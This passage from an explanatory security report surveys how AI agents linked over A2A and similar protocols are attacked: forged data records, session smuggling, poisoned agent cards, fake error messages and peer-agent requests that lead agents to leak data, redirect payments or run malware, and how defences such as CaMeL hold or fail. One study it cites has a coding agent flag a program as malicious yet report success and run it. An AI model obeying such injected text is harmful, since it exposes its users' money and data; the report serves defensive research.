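*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The agent then carries on with its user's task, using data that the attacker chose.

The technique exploits the punctuation that separates one record from the next, such as quotation marks, braces and line breaks. An ordinary program reads this punctuation by strict rules, but a language model goes by what the text looks like. If the body of an email contains something that looks like the start of another email, the model may treat it as a second email from whichever sender the attacker typed. The imitation doesn't have to be exact. With GPT-5.2, attacks on structured records still worked in 36% to 43% of cases when Choi and colleagues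 replaced the correct punctuation with curly quotes, dollar signs or other substitutes.

In one test, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered simple questions, such as who had written the first comment, about data that contained a forged entry. The models returned the attacker's answer in 31% to 43% of cases for structured records and in 33% to 100% for lists of web page elements. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

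Choi and colleagues then ran complete agents with GPT-5.2 on an adapted version of the AgentDojo benchmark. Instruction injections succeeded in 0.2% of attempts and data injections in 49.1%. A widely available injection filter detected about a third of the instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. So the low success rates developers now report for instruction injection don't show that a model can resist forged data.

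One tested defence resembles the arrangement between the manufacturer and its research firm. One model reads untrusted material but has no tools, and it returns only extracted values to a second model, which decides what to do. The purchasing agent similarly receives a report but never sees the pages behind it. This separation cut the success rate of data injection from 49.1% to 25.0%. The remaining attacks worked because the reading model extracted the wrong values and the deciding model used them. Adding strict tracking of where each value came from stopped all the attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without any defence.

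The technique also worked on commercial products. A planted product review made browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click a "Buy Now" button instead of opening more reviews. A comment on the code-sharing site GitHub, forged to look like a project maintainer's, led Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run the attacker's command. These coding tools ask the user for approval first, but they base their explanation of the command on the forged data, so the request looks routine. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack but that his team knew of no fix, released or planned. No one had publicly reported its use outside research.

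To attack the manufacturer, the attacker could try to fool either agent with a forged record. A forged record on the supplier's page could lead the research agent to treat the new account number as coming from the firm's own supplier database, and the firm would then report it with more confidence. Alternatively, the forged text could survive into the report, where the purchasing agent could mistake it for an entry from the contract archive. This is harder because the research agent would have to copy the forged punctuation closely enough, and the attacker would have to know how the manufacturer's software presents data to its model. Incomplete imitations worked less well in the tests, succeeding in 12% to 20% of cases across the six models.

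Attackers can learn the format of a public product by running it themselves or reading its code. A purchasing agent that a company built for its own use would give them less to study. Choi and colleagues did not test passing forged data from one organisation's agent to another's, so the success rate of the full attack is unknown.

### Questions and requests during an open conversation

A report gives the attacker only one message, but an A2A session can last much longer. Both agents can refer back to earlier messages, and the partner's agent can send more before its final answer. In October 2025, Unit 42 showed how a malicious agent could exploit the time before that answer, in an attack it named agent session smuggling.

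Both demonstrations used a financial assistant that asked an outside research assistant for news about the AI market. In the first, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. While answering them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its standing instructions, its tools and the formats they accept, and its earlier conversation with the user. The log contains 17 entries for this exchange between the original request and the final answer, but the user would normally see only the market news at the end.

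The second demonstration ended with the purchase of the ten shares. The research assistant claimed that the request needed more processing, and the financial assistant took four actions unrelated to the news. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew about the purchasing tool, from public information or an earlier leak like the one in the first demonstration. An attacker could therefore begin with questions and use the answers to make a precise request. In the manufacturer's case, the research agent might ask which suppliers have invoices due, supposedly to focus its report on them.

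Unit 42 published no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack in real use. It considers MCP less suitable for such attacks because an MCP server usually handles each call separately and has no model of its own to adapt its messages.

### From a web page to a malicious partner agent

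Unit 42's attacker controlled the research assistant from the start. A hidden passage on a supplier's page would have to make an honest agent behave like that assistant, which is harder than getting it to put a false line in a report.

The passage must still affect the agent when it talks to the manufacturer. This is easiest if the agent reads the page during that session, for example because the manufacturer has just asked about that supplier. If the agent read the page during an earlier task, the passage must have changed the agent's memory or settings. In *AgentWorm*, the attack writes its instructions into a configuration file that the software loads at the start of every session, and the model then treats them as authoritative. That attacker sent the agent messages over several turns, which the author of a web page can't do. But *Share-Borne AI Virus* shows that a single document can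 place an attacker's goal in an assistant's memory.

The hijacked agent also has to think of suitable questions itself, because the author of the page can't see the manufacturer's answers and so can only describe an aim in the passage. This gives the agent's model several chances to return to its proper task or notice that something is wrong. The attack also requires the firm's software to let the model send questions in the middle of a task, so software that delivers only a finished report would prevent it.

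Stealing information takes one more step because the manufacturer's answers go to the research firm. The research agent would have to forward them to the attacker, for example by requesting an address on the attacker's server. An unauthorised payment doesn't need this step because the money goes straight to the attacker.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses known incidents, reports that attacks have gained stages. Those of 2023 had two or three, while some later ones had as many as five, and some left a foothold that survived from one session to the next. Most of what the attacker needs has therefore worked in at least one setting, but none of these studies demonstrates the full sequence, in which a web page makes one company's agent interrogate another's.

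### Instructions in the agent card

An agent card can carry instructions before the two agents have exchanged any work. Software that delegates tasks often gives its model the cards of all available agents so that it can choose among them. The description on each card becomes part of the model's input, just as the text of a web page would.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* reports a simulated attack in which a host agent collects the cards of outside agents, including a hotel-booking agent whose description contains hidden instructions. Later, a user asks for a hotel room and supplies a name, travel dates and payment card details. The host's model reads the request together with the stored cards. Following the hidden instructions, it sends all the booking data to the attacker's address, then passes the task to the hotel agent, so the booking goes ahead normally. Keysight, which sells a product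 that simulates this attack, gives no success rate. Cohen's talk abstract, *One Agent to Rule Them All*, identifies the same weakness and adds phishing and spread to further agents as possible consequences.

The attacker has to know or guess that the host passes the card's text to its model unchanged. It also helps to know which tools the host has. Keysight's host had a tool that could send data to any web address, and the attack would have failed without one.

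Even a card that contains no instructions can influence which agent gets a task. Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a Gemini model 106 requests to book flights, along with a genuine card and a rival one for the same service. The models chose the card with the more positive description about 98% of the time, and about 84% when the two descriptions were closer in tone. The effect matters most where an agent picks its partners from an open directory. The manufacturer has already chosen its research firm, so a more flattering card would not help an attacker much.

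A hidden passage on a supplier's page would not normally change the research firm's card, because the firm publishes it on its own server and its agent has no reason to edit the card. To use this route against the manufacturer, the attacker would have to break into that server, find a dishonest partner, or hijack a research agent that has permission to update its own card.

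## Why does the internal agent believe its partner?

Whichever route the attacker's text takes, nothing happens at the manufacturer until the purchasing agent acts on it. Three sources of implicit trust make that likely, and they come into play in the order in which a message travels:

- the manufacturer has approved the research firm, so its systems let the firm's messages in;
- the software around the purchasing agent's model may present those messages as if a user had written them;
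- the model may comply with another agent more readily than with a stranger or a web page.

Managers approve partners, programmers write the software, and the company that trains the model shapes its habits. Because different people control these sources of trust, fixing one leaves the others unchanged.

### What the manufacturer approved

Before signing the contract, the manufacturer checked the research firm's finances, reputation and handling of data. Those checks could not cover the web pages the firm's agent reads, which can change the day after approval.

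*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides trust between agents into strength (how far one agent accepts another's claims), scope (which information and actions the trust covers) and revocability (how fast someone can withdraw permissions). It argues that many current systems assume a baseline of trust without specifying any of these.

The manufacturer's approval has the same gap. Its managers hired the firm for market data, but the software accepts anything the firm's agent sends, including a supplier's bank details. An experienced buyer might wonder why a market-research firm is sending bank details. Unless the software limits the firm's agent to market data, the manufacturer depends on the model to detect the mismatch.

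The same study also tested the effect of trust directly. One agent asked for sensitive information that another agent held, and the researchers varied the level of trust between them. Across 1,488 chains of interaction, risk rose with trust, although some systems were more sensitive to the setting than others. The experiment shows that developers can adjust how much agents trust each other.

### Why a valid signature does not help

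Suppose the research firm signs every report cryptographically. The report *r* depends on what the firm's agent read:

*r* = *f*(*q*, *p*₁, …, *pₙ*)

Here *q* is the manufacturer's request, *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the web pages, and *f* is whatever the agent does with them. The firm signs *r* with its private key, and the manufacturer checks the signature against *r* using the firm's public key. If the check succeeds, the manufacturer knows that someone with the firm's private key signed *r* and that nobody has altered it since.

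Now the attacker changes *p*₁. The agent writes a different report, *r*′, with false payment details, and the firm signs that one instead. The signature check succeeds again because it does not use the pages.

Encrypting the connection between the two companies fails for the same reason, because the attacker's text is in the report before it is sent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reaches a similar conclusion from three studies of attacks that spread between agents. The attacker didn't need access to the channels in any of them, because each compromised agent passed the attack on through its normal connection. This would also explain why identity checks made almost no difference to injection in Nguyen and Husain's test.

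Authentication still helps against impersonation. Some systems identify an agent only by the name it supplies, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker can then pass off a malicious result as a trusted agent's evaluation.

### When software treats a partner as the user

Once the message is inside, the manufacturer's software has to put it somewhere in the model's input. If the purchasing agent asked the research firm a question, the software can present the answer as tool output, which developers train models to treat as data. But the research firm also sends reports unprompted. The purchasing agent is then receiving a task, and the simplest design puts the message where a user's request would normally go. Models learn to carry out what appears in that position.

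This design is natural for agents built to serve other agents. In many systems, a coordinating agent, often called an orchestrator, divides a job among sub-agents, which carry out its instructions without checking them independently, as the survey describes. The orchestrator is such a sub-agent's only user. This arrangement makes sense within one company's system, but it becomes dangerous when the same software starts taking tasks from outside.

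The poisoned agent card in Keysight's hotel-booking demonstration exploited a related flaw. The host's model used the attacker's description as guidance for its own plan.

People can make the same mistake as the model. Some chat interfaces show users the messages agents exchange while working on a request, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* suggests that users take these messages as evidence of thorough teamwork and trust the resulting recommendation. At the manufacturer, the employee who releases payments might be reassured to see that two agents had handled the supplier's new account number, although one had only repeated what the other told it.

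### What A2A's developers advise

A2A does not require a company to believe its partners. Version 1.0.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the systems it connects as "independent, potentially opaque". In *a2a samples*, the project's collection of example code, the maintainers ask developers of production software to treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted. They ask for the same treatment of everything the agent sends, including its agent card, messages, finished results and task statuses.

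The maintainers give this advice in a disclaimer to demonstration code, and each developer is responsible for following it. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* expects many to do so, because the industry has long experience of building web interfaces. It also expects attackers to assume, sometimes correctly, that defences against prompt injection are minimal or absent. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* likewise attributes the risks to how companies implement and use the protocol.

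Even a developer who takes seriously the advice to treat input as untrusted may find it hard to apply. In ordinary software, it means checking the input's format and ensuring that the program never executes it. A program can confirm that an account number has the right number of digits, but the attacker's account number would pass the same check. The purchasing agent's model also has to read the report for it to be of any use.

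### False errors and status reports

That disclaimer's mention of task statuses matters because agents rely on one another's progress reports to decide what to do next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this reliance.

In their basic scenario, a user asks a system of several agents to read a web page or a file. The content imitates an error message saying that the material can only be viewed by running it as a program. The agent that opened the page or file reports this as the result of its task. To complete the user's request, the orchestrator tells another agent to run the program, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

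Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The agent that read the page reports what it found there, so the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a trusted agent's status report. The agent that runs the program then obeys its own orchestrator.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran each variant ten times. A malicious web page got the system to download and run a program in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on how the framework coordinated its agents. These are the averages the paper reports, and averaging its results for individual models would give somewhat higher figures. Three older injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

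The attack's success rate depended heavily on how it was delivered. When a single page contained both the false error and the program, the attack worked in only 19% to 22% of runs on AutoGen. A picture of the text worked in 27% to 36%. With a local file in place of a web page, the success rate ranged from 3% on MetaGPT to 77% on one version of AutoGen.

A model's caution often did not stop the attack. When a user asked directly for the same kind of malicious code, systems built on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Yet the web attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with that model. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code. It still reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the program.

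These models date from 2024, and developers have had time to train newer ones against such false errors. The agents also all belonged to one system on one user's computer and had permission to run code. The purchasing agent has no such permission, so an attacker would need a milder version of the attack, in which the research agent reports that it can't finish a supplier's profile until it knows which invoices are open. The research agent could send this message in A2A's task status field, and the purchasing agent has a reason to help because it needs the report.

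### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared sources of the same malicious command. They tried to make 18 models install malware by three routes:

- a direct request, typed in by the attacker, to an agent that could use the computer's command line;
- a poisoned document, with the request in tiny white text, which the agent retrieved while answering an innocent user's question;
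- a peer agent, which read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent with access to the command line.

For each route, they tested six versions of the malicious prompt, running each up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if it installed the malware even once. The figures below come from the latest version of the paper and differ from the often-quoted ones. The middle column shows how many of the 108 model-prompt combinations succeeded, according to the paper's detailed results.

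| Route | Models that complied at least once | Combinations that succeeded | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 94.4% | about 74% | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Poisoned document | 83.3% | about 58% | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Peer agent | 100% | about 81% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The 100% for peer agents is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model counted as compromised after one success in as many as 18 runs. Across combinations of model and prompt, peer requests were clearly more successful than poisoned documents but only slightly more successful than direct requests. The difference is concentrated in models that otherwise resisted fairly well, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini complied with everything, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 ran the malware for all six prompts when the attacker asked directly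 but for only four when a peer did.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser rules to other agents than to people, probably because safety training has concentrated on conversations with people. They say their design isolates trust between agents as the only relevant factor, but this is doubtful because at least two other things changed along with the source.

One change is in the wording. The direct requests and the poisoned documents surrounded the command with alarming text, such as an order to ignore prior knowledge or a demand for immediate action written with digits in place of letters, while the peer agent sent only the command. A model that refused the alarming version may have reacted to that text rather than to where the command came from. The other change is in the standing instructions, which told the receiving agent that other agents would call on it to complete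 operations. A fairer comparison would have a human user send the bare command too.

The experiment therefore better supports the more modest claim that a hand-off can remove the features that make a request look suspicious. The research agent's summary of the supplier's page could have the same effect.

A follow-up test shows that the success of the peer route depends on the receiving agent's tools. Lupinacci and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only a tool for testing network connections. The attacker could still insert a command into the tool's input through a direct request or a poisoned document. But the peer route failed with all three models, because the receiving agent kept only the network address from the message. When the researchers supplied a more flexible tool, whose ordinary options include starting other programs, the peer route worked again with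 all three.

The purchasing agent's payment tool is closer to the flexible one. Every payment needs a payee, so an attacker can supply a false one as a normal input without having to hide it.

### The effect of a familiar name

Lupinacci and colleagues used models available by July 2025. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included some newer models and varied the source of the attack in a more realistic setting. Its 120 scenarios were set in simulated workplaces in fields such as finance, law and software. In each, an assistant running on the open-source framework OpenClaw worked through a long conversation with its user and came across the attacker's text in one of three places: a skill file (a document of working procedures for the agent), an email from a trusted sender or a web page.

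Over 2,520 trials, 69.4% of attacks succeeded through skill files, 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the five models, with attack success rates of 55%, 45% and 20%, in the same order. GPT-5.1 was the least resistant, with 90%, 75% and 60%. Both models were more likely to follow an attacker who wrote in a colleague's name than one who wrote on a web page.

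The researchers wrote and refined separate texts for each channel, so the source was again not the only difference. The ranking also depends on the surrounding software. When Sonnet 4.6 ran on the Nanobot framework, email attacks succeeded more often than skill-file attacks (62.5% versus 50%).

In a smaller experiment, Wei and colleagues kept the attacker's text constant and changed how the workplace files identified colleagues. They used eight cases with Sonnet 4.6, and in each the attacker tried to extract five planted secrets by email. When the files listed colleagues by name, the agent could match the sender to a known person, and it leaked all 40 secrets. When the files listed job titles instead, it leaked 19. The drop is large, but the experiment covered only eight cases with one model in one kind of workplace.

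This result suggests that authentication could make the model less careful with a report's contents if the manufacturer's software labels the report as coming from a verified partner, because the label gives the model a familiar identity to match. This is still a guess, since Wei and colleagues studied email senders rather than partner agents.

Impersonating a more senior person did not always work better. In one scenario, an email in the treasurer's name obtained confidential data, while an attempt in the chief financial officer's name failed. Wei and colleagues infer that the agent judges whether a request is plausible for someone in that role. This would help the manufacturer slightly, because bank details would be odd coming from a market-research firm. An attacker could try to get around this by presenting the supplier's change of bank as company news.

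Phrasing the change as news might also help the attacker. In three otherwise similar cases with Sonnet 4.6, two web pages contained instructions to update a record. The agent checked other sources and refused both times, though it repeated the false value in one of its warnings. The third page only stated that two values did not match. The agent accepted this without checking and put the false value into a report for a vice-president. Three cases prove little, but they agree with the finding by Choi and colleagues that false data succeeds where instructions fail.

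Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, never forwarded login credentials or carried out a destructive action. But attacks that changed a configuration or substituted one destination for another, for example by changing the payee of an invoice, succeeded against it in 30% to 35% of cases, compared with 55% to 70% for the other models.

Attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. In eight financial cases, the success rate against Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64. The researchers think that the agent absorbs the team's norms and relationships during the conversation and becomes more willing to follow sources it has come to trust. A research firm that has sent accurate reports for months might gain the same kind of trust if the purchasing agent can still see that history.

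### Tests with an outside agent

The experiments above used either a single agent or agents that all belonged to one system. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) comes closer to the manufacturer's situation. In this benchmark, a personal assistant negotiates on a user's behalf with the agent of an outside company that sells travel, property or insurance. The assistant can read the user's emails, calendar and financial records, and can send messages and change bookings.

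The outside agent does its normal job and slips in attacks that suit the conversation. When acting for an estate agent, it might ask about a client's retirement plans, supposedly to find them a suitable home. In another scenario, it argues that house-hunting is stressful, so the user's assistant should cancel a medical appointment. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, explains that the outside agent drops an attack after a few turns if the user's assistant resists.

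Gomaa and colleagues ran 864 attacks against seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts to obtain private information succeeded 37% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and attempts to cause an unwanted action or choice succeeded 2% to 60% of the time. The more capable models completed more tasks but also leaked more private information.

The 60% figure mostly covers attempts to sell the user something too expensive or unsuitable, which made up 60.9% of the 253 attacks in that category. Only 14.6% involved fraudulent or manipulative emails. The privacy results are more worrying for the manufacturer, because asking which invoices are open would seem at least as relevant to a supplier report as asking about retirement plans does to a house purchase.

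In ConVerse, as in Unit 42's session-smuggling demonstrations, the outside agent works for the attacker from the start, unlike the partner in the manufacturer's case. The benchmark measures how often the outside agent succeeds, but it doesn't test the same requests from a user or a web page. Some of the agent's success may therefore come from plausible arguments that would have worked from any source. To measure the effect of trust itself, researchers would have to give one model the same sentence each time and change only its stated source, which could be the user, a web page, an internal agent or an approved partner.

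## Can the whole system be insecure when every agent in it is secure?

Yes. An organisation with many partners has many possible entry points, so the combined risk can be much larger than the risk to its own agent. A protection that works for each agent alone can also fail when one agent passes text to another.

### Ten partners and one internal agent

Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance each month of compromising the manufacturer's purchasing agent directly, for example through a web page the agent reads, and a 3% chance of compromising each of its partner agents. Suppose the purchasing agent now works with ten partners rather than one. These figures are illustrative.

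Let *a* be the monthly chance of a direct compromise, *b* the chance for each partner, *n* the number of partners and *c* the chance that a partner's compromise crosses into the internal system. If all these events are independent, the chance of at least one entry in a month is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *cb*)ⁿ

If every partner compromise crosses over, this is 1 − 0.995 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 27%.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one entry in a month |
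|---|---|
| Every partner compromise crosses | 26.6% |
| Every partner compromise crosses, and direct attacks never work | 26.3% |
| One partner compromise in five crosses | 6.3% |
| One in five crosses, and direct attacks never work | 5.8% |

Making the purchasing agent immune to direct attacks barely changes the total, while cutting the crossing rate to one in five lowers the total by about 20 percentage points. *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (Fleming, De Saint Marc et al., 2026) calls this route through a weaker agent the "Cascading Trust Problem".

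In practice *a* and *c* are partly linked. The crossing rate depends partly on how well the purchasing agent's model resists instructions in a report, so a more resistant model would probably lower both.

It is hard to say whether the real crossing rate is closer to one in five or to certainty. *SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) reviews 197 works on multi-agent security, 44 of them mainly evaluations. In 42 of the 44, the researchers fixed the set of agents before the test began. The other two let agents create more agents, but under a single administrator. These tests therefore provide little evidence about agents that belong to different organisations. Averaging their attack success rates would not give a value for *c* either, because some rates count messages, some agents and some whole runs.

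### When partners share a model

The formula assumes that the ten partners fail independently. If several of them run the same model, one attack text could work on all of them.

In the extreme case, the ten partners always fail together and count as one. The chance of at least one entry is then 1 − 0.995 × 0.97, or about 3.5%, much lower than before. But the average number of compromised partners per month is still 0.3. The manufacturer would face compromised partners about once in three years instead of once in four months, and all ten would be compromised at once. Checking one firm's report against another's would not help much, because both could contain the same false payment details.

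The 3% would probably rise. An attacker who can reach ten firms with one text has more reason to spend money perfecting it. The crossing rate could also rise if the purchasing agent runs the same model as the research firm, because the text has already worked on that model.

Dziemian and colleagues provide some evidence on how often an attack that works on one model also works on others. They took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on every model. About 53% worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had originally broken GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%. Using a more resistant model therefore helps more than using a different model from the one a partner agent uses.

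Studies of ordinary errors also suggest that agents' failures are correlated. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer, on a scale where zero means no more often than chance. Among 38 models, the pairs with the most similar patterns in their text averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Diversity seems to reduce shared errors without removing them. Both studies tested models with questions rather than injections, so the results support the general point about correlation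 but don't provide a number for the formula.

### How CaMeL protects a single agent

Some failures arise in the hand-off between agents, even when every agent works as designed. The arithmetic leaves these out because it treats each agent as either compromised or not. The clearest example involves CaMeL, one of the strongest known protections for a single agent.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It doesn't try to recognise malicious text. It arranges the software so that text from outside never reaches the model that decides what to do. This builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe the pattern as a separation of duty between two models, to which CaMeL adds a third component:

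- The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and what to do with the results, which it never sees.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a date or an amount. It can't call tools.
- The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result as a variable, with tags that record where the value came from and who may read it.

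The interpreter can also apply security policies. A policy is a small function that receives the requested tool call, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to draft a payment for an invoice, using the bank account in the contract archive. The planning model writes a program that fetches the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount, looks up the account and drafts the payment. The program is finished before anything reads the invoice. Hidden instructions in the invoice could still mislead the quarantined model into returning a wrong amount, but they can't cause a second payment because the program has no line for one. A policy could also deny any payment whose account number isn't tagged as coming from the contract archive.

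*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. But Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of the benchmark's banking tasks it completed.

Even without policies, CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, a term that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapts from systems security to agents. An agent's control flow is its choice of tool calls and their order. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines those calls based on what the tools return. An agent or a system of agents has control-flow integrity if it follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes,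 but it can't add a branch.

### Three protected agents leak applicant data

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether this guarantee holds when CaMeL agents work together. They connected three CaMeL agents, each using GPT-5.2 as both the planning and the quarantined model. The orchestrator receives the user's request, the SQL agent can query a database of job applicants, and the notification agent can send Slack messages and emails. The user asks the system to send a summary of the applicants' data to a colleague named Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

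1. The orchestrator's planning model writes a program that gets the data from the SQL agent, has the quarantined model summarise it and passes the summary to the notification agent.
2. The SQL agent runs its query and returns the data, including the planted instruction. Its planning model doesn't see the result.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model writes the summary, which still carries the attacker's instruction. The interpreter inserts the summary into a sentence that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie. The orchestrator's planning model doesn't see the summary either.
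4. The notification agent receives that whole sentence as its user's request. Its planning model therefore reads the attacker's instruction, and writes a program that sends the Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

The orchestrator and the SQL agent ran the same programs as they did without an attack. The notification agent also did what CaMeL requires, since it followed a plan based on an instruction from its user, the orchestrator. That instruction contained a stranger's text. This is a pure case of boundary laundering, because no agent broke its own rules. The earlier attacks by Triedman and colleagues hijacked systems that had no protection like CaMeL's.

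The three agents ran without security policies. A policy against emailing outside addresses would have stopped this leak, but one that relied on tags might have missed it, because ordinary CaMeL doesn't pass the summary's tags to the next agent.

Protecting each agent separately still has some value. Peters-Gill and colleagues also recreated OMNI-Leak, an attack in which text in a public database makes an SQL agent query a private one. When CaMeL protected each agent, the attack failed in all five trials. The attack depends on adding a step to the plan of the agent that reads the text, which CaMeL prevents.

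### Why the guarantee does not add up

One successful attack shows that a system can lack control-flow integrity even if every agent in it has that property. Peters-Gill and colleagues also make a general claim about hierarchical systems, in which each agent except the top one has a single parent that calls it like a tool and acts as its user. They claim that any such system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if all its agents have it.

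The claim rests on what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result to its user.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the first tool with a given input, then call the second with an input that depends on the first result. The two tools may be the same one, and another agent counts as a tool.

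These are modest demands. An agent that couldn't use one result in its next step would be of little use.

The proof starts with an agent *A* that has a tool *T* whose output is untrusted. Since the system has at least two agents, *A* has either a child or a parent. If it has a child, some instruction makes *A* call *T* and then give the child an instruction that depends on the output. If it has a parent, some instruction makes the parent call *A*, receive *T*'s output and call *A* again with an instruction that depends on it. Either way, an agent receives untrusted data as its user's instruction, and its plan can depend on that data. The system as a whole therefore has no plan determined by trusted information alone.

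The claim is only that some instruction exposes the system. Everyday instructions may not, and the claim includes no probability. Even when an injected instruction reaches a planning model, the model may not follow it. The proof doesn't apply if the software lets an agent send its children only fixed instructions from a list, because the second part of the assumption is then false. This restriction is a possible defense, but it would make the system much less flexible.

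Yang and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that "local protection does not imply path closure", meaning that blocking one step of an attack doesn't secure the system if another route leads to the same harm. They call failures that appear only when agents or steps are combined "composition-induced", and the applicant leak fits that description. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more broadly that developers should harden the whole system and expect individual components to be unreliable.

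### Which hand-offs are dangerous for the manufacturer

Suppose the purchasing agent and the research firm's agent both run CaMeL. Which agent started the exchange then determines whether the hidden passage can change the purchasing agent's plan.

If the purchasing agent asked for the report, it is the parent, and the report comes back like any other tool output. The interpreter stores it in a variable and the planning model doesn't read it, so an instruction hidden in the report can't add a payment. The danger comes later, if the purchasing agent includes part of the report in a request to another of the manufacturer's agents, such as one that updates supplier records. That agent's planning model would then receive the attacker's text as an instruction.

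If the research firm sends the report unprompted and the manufacturer's software treats it as a task, the research agent acts as the parent. Its message goes directly to the purchasing agent's planning model, so boundary laundering requires only the first hand-off.

An attacker can redirect a payment without changing the program's plan. Suppose the program takes the bank account number from the report and drafts the payment. If the attacker has put a false number in the report, control-flow integrity holds and the money still goes to the wrong account. Only a policy on where account numbers may come from would prevent this. Choi and colleagues found the same gap in their tests, where separating the two models halved the success rate of forged data but didn't reduce it to zero.

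### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose an extension called multi-CaMeL. Ordinarily, an agent calls another with a single piece of text. In multi-CaMeL, the call contains a message, which the receiving agent's planning model reads as its instruction, and a set of named variables, which the planning model can't read. For example, the calling agent could put a summary in a variable and use the message to tell the notification agent to send that summary to Julie. The receiving agent's program fetches the variable when it runs, after the planning model has finished.

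Asking the calling agent to keep the two apart would not be enough, because a planning model can make mistakes. The interpreter therefore enforces two rules:

- The message must not depend on the output of any tool. The rule covers all tools, so nobody has to decide which ones are trustworthy.
- A variable keeps its tags when it passes from one agent to another, so a policy can still take its origin into account.

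Control-flow integrity follows from the first rule. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. No message in that plan contains tool output, so the plans of the agents it calls also depend only on trusted information, and the same holds at each lower level of the hierarchy. Inserting each agent's plan at the point where its parent calls it gives a single plan for the whole system, which therefore also depends only on trusted information.

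Untrusted data can still affect which branch of a plan the system follows. If the plan says to order from one supplier if delivery takes less than two weeks and from another if it takes longer, a false delivery time on a web page can change which supplier gets the order. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation. Multi-CaMeL does not meet the stricter standard used by Garby and colleagues, under which changing the untrusted inputs must not change the distribution of the system's actions and outputs, except by preventing the system from finishing.

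Multi-CaMeL's interpreter also inherits from CaMeL a flaw that Garby and colleagues identified. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a condition that depends on protected data is met. When the program skips the change, the interpreter has no new value to tag, so the flag keeps its clean tag even though its value now reveals that the condition wasn't met. Untrusted data could affect a message in the same indirect way without the interpreter detecting it. The argument above assumes a correct interpreter, and the existing one is not yet fully correct.

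### How the protocol performed

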